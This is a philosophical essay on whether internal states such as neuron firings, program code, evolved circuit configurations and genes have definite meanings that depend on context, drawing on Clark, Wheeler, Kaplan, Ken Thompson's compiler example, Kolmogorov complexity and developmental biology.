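# Context-dependent meaning in the internal states of learned systems, and the myth of the self-contained code

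## Clark's argument that a code need not describe what it produces

Biologists say that genes code for traits, and neuroscientists say that the firing of brain cells codes for sights or movements. Engineers who study artificial neural networks say that patterns of numbers inside the networks represent places, colours or facts. In each case, they treat one part of a larger system as carrying a meaning. But such a part rarely produces anything by itself, and its effects often depend on what surrounds it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a part like that can have a definite meaning.

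Clark (1998), in *Where Brain, Body and World Collide*, cites recordings that Roberto Caminiti and colleagues made from cells that help to command a monkey's reaching movements. Each cell fires most strongly for reaches in one direction, called its preferred direction, but that direction changes when the arm starts from a different position. An observer who sees only that the cell is firing hard therefore cannot tell which way the hand will move. The firing might mean nothing by itself, it might mean different directions in different postures, or it might mean a single thing that nobody has yet described properly.

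### Vehicles, contents and consumers

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan says that representations have both a physical form, which lets them cause things to happen, and content. The physical or numerical state is the *vehicle*. Its *content* is what it represents, or what it instructs the rest of the system to do. The two need not resemble each other. For example, the word "large" is itself small. For the reach cell, the vehicle is the firing rate, and the puzzle is about the content.

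A vehicle has its effects through a *consumer*, the later part of the system that uses the vehicle and whose behaviour depends on it. The reach cell's consumer is the circuits further along the motor pathway and, ultimately, the muscles. *Context* is anything else that helps determine the content, such as other active units, the rest of the input, the consumer or the environment. For the reach cell, it includes the arm's starting position.

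An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number, its *activation*, from the numbers that other units pass to it. A *weight* is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training determines the weights, which ordinarily then stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change.

In a *distributed representation*, many units together represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. Brains seem to work this way too. Clark notes that cells in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, at first seem to specialize in particular shapes but also respond a little to many other stimuli, and that these small responses can carry significant information across a population of cells. Attention and the current task also alter the responses. In artificial networks the patterns for different items can overlap, and Clark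 (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, counts generalization to new cases and resistance to damage among the benefits. The drawback is that an observer can learn rather little from one unit's activity alone.

### The two myths

In *Twisted Tales*, the philosopher of cognitive science Andy Clark (1998) argued that causal complexity is not in itself a good reason to abandon the ideas of inner programs, genes "for" traits, or internal representations. Researchers kept finding that the phenomena they studied had many causes, some inside the organism and some outside, and that many of these causes affected one another. Some critics took this as a threat to all three ideas. Clark accepted the complexity but argued that people who see it as a reason to abandon these ideas generally make at least one of two errors.

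Clark's essay on brain, body and world gives an example from research on the monkey's motor cortex. Marc Schieber and Lyndon Hibbard found that moving a single finger goes with activity across almost the whole hand area, not just in a separate cluster of cells for that finger, as neuroscientists had once expected. Precise movements of one finger even take more activity than some whole-hand grasps. Schieber conjectures that grasping evolved first. Tendons and muscles link the fingers, so a simple command closes the whole hand, and to move one finger the brain has to modify that command and hold the other fingers back. If he is right, the cortical signal for moving one finger suits a hand with those tendons. Someone who had a complete record of the signal but knew nothing about the hand could hardly work out what movement would follow.

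Does the signal still code for the movement? The argument that it does not runs like this:

1. A state codes for an outcome only if it amounts to a full description of that outcome.
2. Where many causes combine to produce an outcome, no inner state amounts to a full description of it.
3. So where many causes combine to produce an outcome, no inner state codes for it.

The argument is valid. Clark rejects premise 1, which he calls the *myth of the self-contained code*.

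Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, finds that people do hold premise 1, on both sides of the dispute about genes. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela compared DNA with a country's constitution, which plays an essential part in the country's history but doesn't contain the information that specifies it. They wrote that to say genes specify an organism is to confuse "essential participation with unique responsibility". On the other side, Charles DeLisi in 1988 called the chromosomes of a fertilized egg "the complete set of instructions for development". All three accepted the standard that Wheeler and Clark call strong instructionism, but DeLisi thought that genes meet it and Maturana and Varela thought that they don't.

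Clark's case against the myth of the self-contained code starts with things that everyone agrees are codes. Even for these, he points out, the notions of code, program and information content make sense "only relative to an assumed ecological backdrop". Wheeler's example is a C program, which is nearly useless without a working operating system. Programmers still regard C programs as instructions despite this dependence.

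Clark also describes factory robots that fit small parts into one another, where a slight misalignment ruins the match. Engineers can write a controller with feedback loops that detect each failure and try again at a slightly different angle, or they can mount the arms on rubber joints that give a little and let the parts slide into place. With the rubber joints, the controller doesn't specify the small adjustments that bring the parts together. Clark uses the case to show how a body can reduce a controller's work, but it also counts against premise 1. If coding required a full description, we would have less reason to call the controller for the rubber-jointed arms a program for assembling the parts than the one with feedback loops, and that is hard to accept.

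The comparison with C shows that an incomplete state may still be a code, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular neuron or gene is one. We don't need a philosophical argument to establish that a C program instructs a machine, because people designed C and documented what its operations do, whereas neurons have no such documentation.

Clark calls the second error the *myth of explanatory equality*. Biologists say that genes code for traits, but do not say this of other factors, such as the temperature of the nest. A critic who accepts the myth assumes that biologists speak this way because they believe genes are the main causes of traits. When many factors turn out to contribute similar amounts, the critic concludes that there is no reason to treat any of them as special.

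Against this, Clark distinguishes explaining why something happened from describing everything that caused it. Ordinary explanations do the first and leave out most of the causes. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, a collection that includes *Twisted Tales*, observe that explanations are rarely exhaustive. Their example is an Aunt Edna who became giddy at Thanksgiving dinner. The fermentation of grapes in France and the chemistry of alcohol in the brain are both part of the causal story, but a good explanation omits them and mentions the states of mind, hers and those of the people around her, that led her to drink so much wine. Keil and Wilson admit that they cannot yet specify why some causal links belong in an explanation and others do not.

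This seems right, but it helps a defender of codes less than they might hope, because a factor can deserve special mention in an explanation without carrying any content. An investigator can correctly blame a house fire on a dropped match and leave the oxygen out of the report, but the match does not code for the fire.

### What the reply leaves undone

Clark's two replies remove an objection to talk of representation, but they do not say which states represent. Wheeler explains why this matters. Premise 1 was false, but it separated the code, which supposedly contained the whole plan, from everything else, which was treated as building material. Anyone who drops the premise needs another way to separate them, because calling one factor a code means treating the others as its backdrop. Wheeler rejects the view that a state codes for whatever it reliably varies with. Parts of the backdrop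 also vary with the outcome, so far too many things would count as codes.

Wheeler and Clark (1999), in *Genic representation*, appeal to the normal ecological context. Many factors interact to produce a behaviour or a bodily form, but a state can play a special role among them relative to the surroundings in which it normally operates. This works for the tendons and the operating system, which stay much the same from one occasion to the next. It works less well for the reach cell, because the arm starts from different positions, all of them normal, and the cell's preferred direction differs between them. A description of what a state means can leave out the context only if the context stays fixed, and in most of the harder cases, in brains and in artificial networks, it changes from one moment to the next.

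Clark offered a positive account of representation in the same year, in his essay on embodiment. He proposed that an inner state represents something if its role is to stand in for that thing, and he distinguished weak stand-ins from strong ones. A weak stand-in carries information about a thing and helps to control behaviour. His example is a population of cells whose activity closely tracks the body's orientation, which the brain uses in skilled action. A strong stand-in can also guide appropriate behaviour when the thing is absent or does not exist. Clark regards strong stand-ins as the clearest cases of representation, and he uses them to answer the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who doubted that talk of representation fits systems in constant two-way exchange with their surroundings.

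Skilled reaching offers a possible example of an internal surrogate. Signals from the arm about its position take between 200 and 500 milliseconds to become usable, yet people correct a reach within the first 70 milliseconds. Rick Grush and others have suggested that the brain contains an emulator, a circuit that uses the arm's previous state and the latest commands to predict the feedback before it arrives. Grush also conjectured that the same circuit can run without movement, which would explain how people rehearse an action in imagination and why doing so improves their performance in sport. A circuit that does this is a surrogate for the arm in a fairly literal sense.

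The weak condition seems too broad. The metal strip in an old thermostat carries information about the temperature and controls the heating, yet few people see a need to say it has representations. Clark allows that extending the notion to states that merely bear information may be problematic. The strong condition is a better test, but showing that a state represents something doesn't show what its content is, or that it has one content rather than several rival ones. If the emulator does stand in for something, it could be the position of the arm, the signals that will shortly come back from the arm, or the effect of the last command.

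### What "definite meaning" can demand

People who ask whether an internal state has a definite meaning may be asking for any of three things:

1. *A full description.* The state by itself contains everything needed to work out the outcome.
2. *Context-free content.* The state has the same content wherever and whenever it occurs.
3. *Definite content within a context.* Once the context is settled, one reading is right and its rivals are wrong.

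Clark's argument refutes the idea that a code must fully describe what it produces, but not the idea that its content must be independent of context. A word in a codebook can stand for the same ship in every message without describing the ship. Similarly, a state could fall far short of a full description and still mean the same thing in every context.

Some people have doubted that representations in general have context-free content. In *Writing and Representation*, a working paper from the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Agre (1988) lists ideas about representation that he had learned as a student and come to distrust. One is that representations have the same content regardless of who is using them, where those users are or what they are doing. Agre prefers to model representations on a sheet of English instructions that you are holding in your hand. The instruction "go through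 the second door on the left" sends people in different corridors through different doors, and people standing in a corridor have no trouble knowing which door it means.

A serious argument on the other side is based on the possibility of error. A state that represents must be able to misrepresent. Wheeler gives the case of someone whose grasp-controlling representations become active but whose beer glass never leaves the table because something intervenes. This counts as failure only if the instruction kept the same content while the rest of the system went wrong, because if the content shifted to match whatever happened, every instruction would succeed. So it can seem that a state must keep its content across contexts to have any content at all.

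The philosopher David Kaplan's work on words such as "I" and "now" shows where that inference goes too far. In *Demonstratives*, which circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989, Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning. The *character* of an expression is a fixed rule that determines its *content* in a given context. For "I" the rule picks out the speaker, and for "now" it picks out the time of speaking. When Ann says "I am hungry now" at noon, the content is that Ann is hungry at noon. When Ben says the same words at midnight, the content is that Ben is hungry at midnight. The sentence has no content independent of context, but each utterance has a definite content, and a listener who took Ann to be talking about Ben would have misunderstood her. The word "I" also doesn't describe Ann, since it contains nothing about her height, job or name.

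In Kaplan's scheme, context determines what Ann has said, and whether she is hungry then determines whether it is true. Error therefore requires content that stays fixed even as the facts or the results of an action vary, but that content can differ between contexts. For example, an instruction to grasp "that glass" can refer to a different glass each evening and still fail on any evening.

Kaplan also applied the distinction to states of mind. He imagined identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing is so carefully matched that even their brain states stay alike. Each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so their beliefs must differ in content, even though the beliefs share a character and the twins' internal states match. Studying either brain alone would not reveal the difference.

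The notation $\chi_v(c)$ denotes the content that vehicle $v$ has in context $c$. Context-free content is the special case in which $\chi_v(c)$ is the same for every $c$. Definite content within a context requires only that $\chi_v(c)$ have a single value for each $c$, and that value may differ between contexts.

That is too easy without a further condition, since anyone can draw up a table that pairs contexts with contents after the event and call it a function. The rule for "I" is more useful than such a table because a person who learns it from a few speakers can apply it to new ones. By contrast, knowing that "bank" can mean the side of a river gives no clue that it can also mean a place to keep money. For an internal state to have a character in a useful sense, a rule that researchers work out in some contexts should hold in new ones.

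The comparison with language also has a weakness. English speakers maintain the rule for "I" among themselves, and applying it requires only one fact about the context, who is speaking. No community maintains a rule for what a neuron or an activation means. The rule must instead come from how the system came to be and how its consumers use the state, and the relevant context could be very large. If a researcher has to specify the entire remaining state of a network to settle the content of one unit, the unit has no meaning worth reporting separately.

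Four questions follow for any state that someone credits with a meaning, and the reach cell can serve to try them out.

1. *What is the vehicle?* For the reach cell it might be one cell's rate of firing, or the pattern across thousands of cells. The choice matters, since a single cell can be ambiguous where the population is not. Clark warns that a vehicle may also be a process spread out in time, or a passing pattern that forms only in response to the current context.
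2. *What reads it?* If an experimenter can recover the direction of the reach from the cell but no later circuit uses the cell in that way, the experimenter has learned something about the brain without having found a message in it.
3. *What changes with context?* When the arm starts from a new position, the firing that goes with a given reach may change, or the use that the later circuits make of the same firing may change, or both. These are different discoveries, and they call for different experiments.
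4. *Is there a stable character?* Perhaps the preferred direction turns by a regular amount as the starting position moves, so that a physiologist who has measured it at a few positions can predict it at the next. Then the cell's firing can contribute something definite at every position, although it contributes something different at each. If the shifts follow no rule, the physiologist has only a list of past readings, and the next starting position could add anything to it.

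## Computer programs that depend on the machine that runs them

Computer programs are useful for studying how something can have a clear meaning and still depend heavily on its context, because programming languages come with documentation. A physiologist, by contrast, has to work out what a cell's firing contributes.

A programmer writes a C program as a text file, called the *source*. A processor cannot run that text directly, so another program, the *compiler*, translates it into a *binary*, a file of numbers that correspond to the processor's basic operations. The operating system loads the binary into memory and connects it to the keyboard, the screen and the disk.

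Wheeler considers a C program's dependence on its operating system harmless. He takes more seriously what he calls non-trivial causal spread, where something outside the supposed code is responsible for a distinctive feature of the outcome. An operating system usually isn't responsible for such features. When two C programs on the same computer print different things, it is normally because their sources differ. But a compiler can supply a specific part of the result that the source leaves out.

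### A number that appears in no source file

Ken Thompson (1984) gave an example from the C compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. C programmers write characters that leave no visible mark, such as a new line, as a backslash and a letter, and the compiler replaces the pair with the character's number. For example, `\n` stands for a new line, which is number 10 in ASCII, the usual table of character numbers. Thompson adds `\v` for the vertical tab, which is number 11.

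The C compiler is itself a C program, so to change it a programmer edits its source and compiles that source with the existing binary. Slightly simplified, the source already contains this line, in which `c` is the letter after the backslash:

```
if (c == 'n') return('\n');
```

The line looks circular, since it defines `\n` as `\n`. It works because the existing binary already has a rule for `\n` and puts 10 in its place. The obvious way to add the vertical tab is a matching line:

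```
if (c == 'v') return('\v');
```

The existing binary rejects this with an error message, because it has no rule for `\v`. The programmer knows what the line is supposed to mean, but no machine can act on it yet. So the programmer looks up the vertical tab in an ASCII chart and writes the number instead:

```
if (c == 'v') return(11);
```

The existing binary accepts this, since 11 is an ordinary number, and produces a new binary that turns `\v` into 11. At this point anyone can read the number in the source. Finally the programmer puts the earlier line back and compiles the source with the new binary:

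```
if (c == 'v') return('\v');
```

This time it works. The number 11 is no longer in any source file, only in the binary, and each later binary gets it from the one before.

The line that failed and the line that worked are identical, and only the binary that compiled them differed. If the programmer had misread the chart and typed 12, the number for starting a new page, the final source would still have been the same. But every `\v` in every program would have produced a new page, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading the source.

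A compiler that turns `\v` into a new page would still be wrong, because C programmers have settled on `\v` as the vertical tab. The number for a character can vary, though. IBM mainframes use a different table, EBCDIC, in which a new line is 21, so a compiler for those machines is right to turn `\n` into 21. In this respect `\n` works rather like "I". Its rule is fixed (use this machine's number for a new line), but the result depends on the machine. Ken Thompson admired the circular line because it contains no number and is therefore correct for any character set.

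Casey Rodarmor's *Whence '\n'?* traces a present-day case in the compiler for the programming language Rust. The compiler's source code does not give the number for a new line. Its developers wrote the first versions in another language, OCaml, and the number came from a line in the OCaml compiler. Later Rust compilers have inherited it.

Ken Thompson also used the method to hide a Trojan horse. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login command, the resulting program would accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. A second change made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled itself, so he could delete them from the compiler's source. After that, compiling the unaltered login source still produced a program that accepted his password.

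The login source is still an instruction to admit people with the right password, and it would be odd to read it as an instruction to admit Ken Thompson just because the compiler mistranslates it. So a program's content isn't simply whatever its consumer does with it. Under the definition of C, the compiler may choose the number for `\v` but may not add a password.

### Description length relative to a machine

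Mathematicians have a theory of how short a description can be, and it does without any such definition of what a program is supposed to do. It has only a machine, a program and an output. If $U(p)$ is what machine $U$ prints when it runs the string of bits $p$, then the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ on $U$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

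The subscript is there because a string may have a short program on one machine and only long ones on another. The *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits the difference. Call a machine universal if it can imitate every other machine. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every string $x$,

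$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}$$

The constant comes from the cost of imitation. To get $V$'s output from $U$, we can take the program for $V$ and put in front of it some bits that make $U$ imitate $V$. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, numbers all the machines and has $U$ begin by reading the number of the one to imitate. If that number is 101 in binary, the program begins 0001101. The three zeros show that the number has three digits, the next 1 ends the count, and 101 follows. A number $i$ with $|i|$ digits therefore takes $2|i|+1$ bits, which gives

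$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + 2|i| + 1$$

The number of extra bits does not depend on $x$. Exchanging the two machines gives a similar inequality in the other direction, and $c_{UV}$ can be the larger of the two extra lengths. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) explains this in terms of programming languages, where the constant can be the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language.

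The constant does not depend on $x$, but it can be enormous. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe how to build a long program into a machine so that a very short program can run it. For example, we can build a machine $V$ from an ordinary universal machine $U$. If the first bit of a program is 0, $V$ runs the remaining bits as $U$ would. If the first bit is 1, $V$ stops reading and prints the full text of *War and Peace*, which is stored inside it.

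$V$ is still universal, and no text needs more than one extra bit on $V$ than on $U$. But the shortest program for *War and Peace* on $V$ is the single bit 1. An English translation has about three million characters, and ordinary compression software shortens it only to millions of bits. If the shortest program on $U$ is five million bits long, the theorem's constant for these two machines must be at least 4,999,999.

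On $V$, the bit picks out the novel, as a codeword can pick out a ship, but it doesn't describe the novel. I hesitate to call it a set of instructions for the novel either. A programmer can change a character's name in a C program that prints the text and get the novel with that name changed, but no change to the single bit would produce a slightly different *War and Peace*. Clark was right that a code need not be a full description, but that doesn't make every trigger for a complicated result a set of instructions for it.

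The example also raises doubt about whether a program has a definite meaning, because if we may choose the machine, we can make any string a program for any text. Kolmogorov's response, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, was that complexities measured on "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is in effect unique. Delahaye and Zenil tested whether natural-looking machines agree. They ran 4,096 very small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, and 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule, and compared how often each family produced each short string. For strings of three bits, both families gave the same ranking by frequency once strings that were mirror images or complements of each other were grouped together.

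There are only eight three-bit strings, so this is slim evidence. *Towards a stable definition* offers no general way to identify the natural machines, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the choice of a reference machine as one of the field's open problems.

The worry is much less serious for an actual program. The theory deals with strings in the abstract, so anyone using it has to choose a machine. An actual file has a particular processor that runs it, and its author wrote it in a particular language. Other possible machines would do something else with the same bits, but the program's meaning is still clear, just as the word "gift" in an English letter is clear even though it means "poison" in German.

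### A circuit that depends on one piece of silicon

C programs can move between machines because engineers design the machines to allow it. They build circuits from parts that affect one another only in a few permitted ways, and they usually add a clock so that brief irregularities in voltage don't matter. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) reports the results of evolving a circuit without these restrictions.

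Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells. A user sets what each cell does, and which neighbours it takes signals from, by loading bits into a memory on the chip. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock or other timing component. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

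He evolved the circuit rather than designing it. A computer generated fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one onto the chip, played the chip five bursts of each tone and scored how much its average output differed between the tones. Strings with higher scores tended to leave more offspring, which combined parts of their parents and carried a few random changes. None of the first fifty could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best configuration made no errors that he could see on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

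To find out which cells mattered, he held cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, and in one case the effect was severe. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

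In the lecture slides *Messy Minds*, Clark uses the chip to show how a working system can draw on any physical property that helps. His account is more dramatic than Adrian Thompson's paper. He gives the circuit 37 working cells, while the paper reports 32. He says the circuit fails if any one of five disconnected cells is disabled, but the paper reports that holding one of them constant had only a small effect. He also says the solution will not run on "the other 49" chips in the population, but the population was fifty configurations, which Thompson tried one after another on a single chip.

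When he loaded the best configuration into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another configuration from the same population was almost perfect in the new region, and a hundred more generations there restored perfect performance.

He also heated the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At about 31°C the output was steady at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz, so the circuit separated the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones with a comfortable margin on both sides. Heating raised the frequencies at which the output switched, and cooling lowered them. At 43°C the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which the population had evolved.

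In a related experiment on a modern chip, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*) evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different rate, around 30 kHz. For comparison, they had loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips. It ran on all of them, at frequencies that differed by less than 6 per cent.

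The 1,800 bits in Adrian Thompson's experiment have a clear meaning as wiring instructions. The manufacturer decided what each bit does to its cell, and the bits do the same in any region of the chip. When Thompson moved the configuration, the cells in the new region took on the wiring that the bits specified, and only the performance changed. The connection between the bits and the tones is much less secure because it depends on small delays and couplings in the silicon that the bits don't specify. This dependence is a clear case of non-trivial causal spread, because the delays provide the timing that any circuit needs to do the task.

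So whether the bits also code for telling the tones apart depends on which contexts we consider. The effect of temperature seems to follow a rule. The boundary moves in a regular direction, and an engineer who had measured it at a few temperatures could probably estimate it at another. The effect of changing the chip seems much harder to predict. Two chips are silent and one runs at 30 kHz, and Whitley and colleagues can infer almost nothing from these results about what their circuit would do on the next chip.

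Adrian Thompson hoped to reduce the dependence by changing the search. He planned to test each configuration on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that it would score well only if it worked on all of them. If this succeeded, the same bits would do the same job on any chip of that type, though they would still describe very little of what the silicon does.

### Whether the program and the machine together are self-contained

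Someone who believes in the self-contained code might reply that a code is a full description once we include the compiler or machine that interprets it. The C source doesn't contain the number 11, but the source and the compiler's binary together do. Likewise, the single bit and machine $V$ together contain every word of *War and Peace*.

For ordinary computing, the reply is right about where the information is. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) applies the same accounting to compression. A fair measure of a compressed file's size includes the instructions for decompressing it, since otherwise someone could store the text in the decompressor and count the file as one bit. If the program needs input, we can include that too, and the whole package then determines the output.

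But the disputed claim was that the program itself must be a full description to count as a code, and it still isn't one. The claim therefore implies that only the pair is a code, not the C program. That is a strange thing to say about a file that programmers write, correct and sell separately from any computer. When a laptop runs a chess game and then a payroll program, the machine is the same both times, and we explain the difference in what it does by the difference in the programs.

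The pair also isn't self-contained in the way the reply needs. If we attach a specification of $V$ to the bit 1, we get a longer string of bits, which needs another machine to read it. If we attach a specification of that machine too, we need a third. The series ends only with a physical machine that runs without needing to be specified, and such a machine produces its output but doesn't describe it.

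For the evolved chip, even writing out the program and the machine together would be hopeless. Adrian Thompson points out that to design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, and would have to include the temperature. That description might be complete, but the search never used one. It changed only the 1,800 bits over 5,000 generations.

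## Genes and the traits they are said to code for

The manufacturer of Adrian Thompson's chip decided what each bit did to the wiring. No one assigned meanings to stretches of DNA, so biologists who say that genes code for traits need another basis for the claim.

People also say that genes code for traits, but they don't say this of environmental causes. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, quotes Frank Sulloway, who reasoned that because traits such as empathy are partly heritable, some genes probably "code for altruistic behavior". If the evidence had pointed to upbringing instead, nobody would have concluded that some kinds of upbringing code for altruism.

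### From DNA to protein

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. In this section, a gene is a stretch of that chain. Proteins are also chains, built from twenty kinds of amino acid, and they carry out most of the chemical processes in a cell.

A cell makes a protein in two stages. In transcription, it uses a stretch of DNA as a template for a similar molecule, messenger RNA (mRNA), which has the base U in place of T. In animals and plants, the cell then cuts some pieces out of the RNA and joins the rest (splicing). In translation, a structure called a ribosome works along the mRNA three bases at a time. At each triplet, a small molecule called a transfer RNA binds to the matching bases with one end and carries an amino acid at the other. The ribosome adds that amino acid to the growing protein chain. At the triplet GAU, for example, it adds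 aspartic acid.

Godfrey-Smith points out that a triplet specifies the same amino acid whatever triplets stand next to it. This is close to context-free content, although what the triplet specifies still depends on the machinery that reads it. For example, UGA normally ends the protein chain, but in human mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan. The rule is arbitrary, roughly as a table of character numbers is. GAU specifies aspartic acid because of the transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them, not because of anything in the chemistry of aspartic acid.

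So biologists can look up what a triplet specifies. They have no such table for traits.

### Alligators and eyes

Alligators have no sex chromosomes. The temperature of the nest determines whether a Mississippi alligator egg becomes male or female. *Genome‐wide DNA methylation patterns harbour signatures of hatchling sex* (Bock, Smaga and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with seven clutches of eggs from a lake in Florida. Researchers kept the eggs at 30°C until the stage when temperature begins to affect sex, then divided them among four temperatures. All 19 hatchlings at 30°C were female. Males made up 15 of 56 hatchlings at 32°C, 16 of 20 at 33.5°C, and 46 of 58 at 34.5°C.

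According to Wheeler, cooler eggs produce females and warmer eggs produce males. But very warm eggs tend to produce females again, though results above 34°C vary a lot between experiments. A biologist who knew an egg's complete DNA sequence but not its temperature could not say which sex would hatch.

A mouse gene can make a fruit fly grow extra eyes, but they are fly eyes rather than mouse eyes. Fruit flies that lack a working copy of a gene called *eyeless* have reduced eyes or none, and mice have a closely related gene, *Pax6*. In *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) switched on *eyeless* in parts of the fly that normally grow into other organs, and eyes formed there. *Novel small-eye allele in paired box gene 6 (Pax6)* recounts that the mouse gene also gave flies extra eyes, on their antennae or legs. These eyes had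 many facets, as fly eyes normally do, whereas a mouse eye has a single lens.

Wheeler suggests that if this gene carries an instruction, it is plausibly "build me an eye here", and that the instruction stays the same when the gene is moved from a mouse to a fly. On this reading, the gene leads to an eye in either animal, but the animal determines what kind, much as `\n` gives a new line on every machine although its numeric code differs.

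I think the experiment supports less than this. The fly's own genes and cells supply everything that makes the eye a fly's eye, so *Pax6* may be closer to the single bit that makes a specially built machine print *War and Peace*. Calcott, in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017), discusses cases like this, in which a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, starts the formation of a whole body part. Biologists call such a protein a permissive cause, as opposed to an instructive one. *Pax6* is also not the only switch. *Targeted expression of teashirt induces ectopic eyes in Drosophila* reports that *teashirt*, a gene biologists first identified by its role in the fly's trunk, also produces extra eyes, and that *teashirt* and *eyeless* turn each other on.

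The instruction doesn't stay the same in every context either. Some springtails, small relatives of insects, have no eyes, yet *Pax6 in Collembola* reports that the *Pax6* gene from an eyeless species produces eyes in flies. The gene also has several roles within a single mouse. According to *Identification of Genomic Regions Regulating Pax6 Expression in Embryonic Forebrain*, it is active in the eye, but also in the pancreas and forebrain, where no eyes grow, and different levels of its protein across the developing cortex help to lay out the cortical areas. "Build an eye here" describes what the gene does in certain tissues of certain animals, and biologists can't use that description to predict anything without knowing which tissues those are.

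The temperature of an alligator's nest also acts as a switch, determining the sex of the embryos. *RNA-seq analysis of the gonadal transcriptome during Alligator mississippiensis temperature-dependent sex determination* identified 41 genes whose activity changed in embryos incubated at 33.5°C, a temperature that produces males. If *Pax6* codes for an eye because it triggers the eye's development, then by the same reasoning 33.5°C codes for a testis. Anyone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second needs to explain how the two cases differ.

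### Causal spread and the developmental systems view

Wheeler and Clark introduced three terms. *Causal spread* occurs when an outcome turns out to depend on something outside the system that people had thought responsible for it. *Explanatory spread* occurs when the extra factor accounts for some distinctive feature of the outcome, so that an adequate explanation has to include it. If someone had overlooked the egg's need for oxygen, discovering it would be causal spread, but it would not help explain why one egg hatches male and another female, whereas temperature does explain that. *Strong instructionism* is a version of the myth of the self-contained code. It requires that someone who knew everything about the coding element and nothing else could in principle predict the outcome's distinctive features.

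Explanatory spread is common in development. Wheeler gives the example of the early vertebrate embryo, in which gravity and acidity help distribute the contents of the egg unevenly. Cell nuclei then end up in different surroundings, which affect their genes differently, and the cells become different tissues. If strong instructionism is correct, then genes rarely code for traits.

*Developmental systems theory* reaches a similar conclusion without needing strong instructionism. Its leading defenders, including Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, take the basic unit of evolution to be the life cycle, a process that rebuilds itself in each generation from many resources. These include genes, the contents of the mother's egg cell and, for humans, exposure to language. They accept that the resources do different things and that biologists should study the differences. But Griffiths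 and Gray hold that there is "nothing that divides the resources into two fundamental kinds", with genes on one side and everything else on the other.

Maturana and Varela's comparison of DNA with a constitution can support this view too. Amending a constitution can change a country's history dramatically, as a mutation can change an animal. But the effect of the amendment depends on courts, parties and neighbouring countries. Similarly, Maturana and Varela hold that the whole network of interactions specifies what a cell is like.

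Clark's reply about explanatory equality doesn't settle this. A developmental systems theorist can agree that biologists may single out a factor without believing that it contributes the most to a trait, and still ask why they single out genes. If the reason is that genes make a difference to traits, the same is true of temperature. If every reason they offer applies equally to other resources, then "code" reflects a habit of biologists rather than a real difference in the organism.

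Griffiths also thinks that giving genes meanings does harm. In *Fearless Vampire Conservator*, he argues that it leads naturally to genetic determinism, and he reports a survey in which biologists who endorsed informational descriptions of genes seemed less interested in how context affects genes. He cautions that this is one preliminary result and deserves little weight.

### Four tests that admit too much

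Wheeler looks for a test of coding that genes pass and nest temperature fails. He tolerates a few exceptions, allowing that the gradient of a protein called bicoid in a fruit fly's egg might count as a representation, but he rejects any test that implies gravity codes for legs. A developmental systems theorist could complain that this assumes there is a difference to find. The complaint is fair, but the search is still informative because each failed test shows something that genes and other factors both do.

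Traits vary with the surroundings as well as with genes, so covariation alone doesn't show that a gene codes for a trait. Hormones can also change traits. *Incubation temperature alters stripe formation and head colouration in American alligator hatchlings* describes treating eggs with a dose of oestradiol that turns embryos female even at a temperature that favours males.

The covariation test also assigns genes contents that biologists would not accept. Human embryos exposed to the drug thalidomide may grow only rudimentary limbs. Griffiths points out that, by this test, the human genome would contain an instruction to grow such limbs in response to thalidomide.

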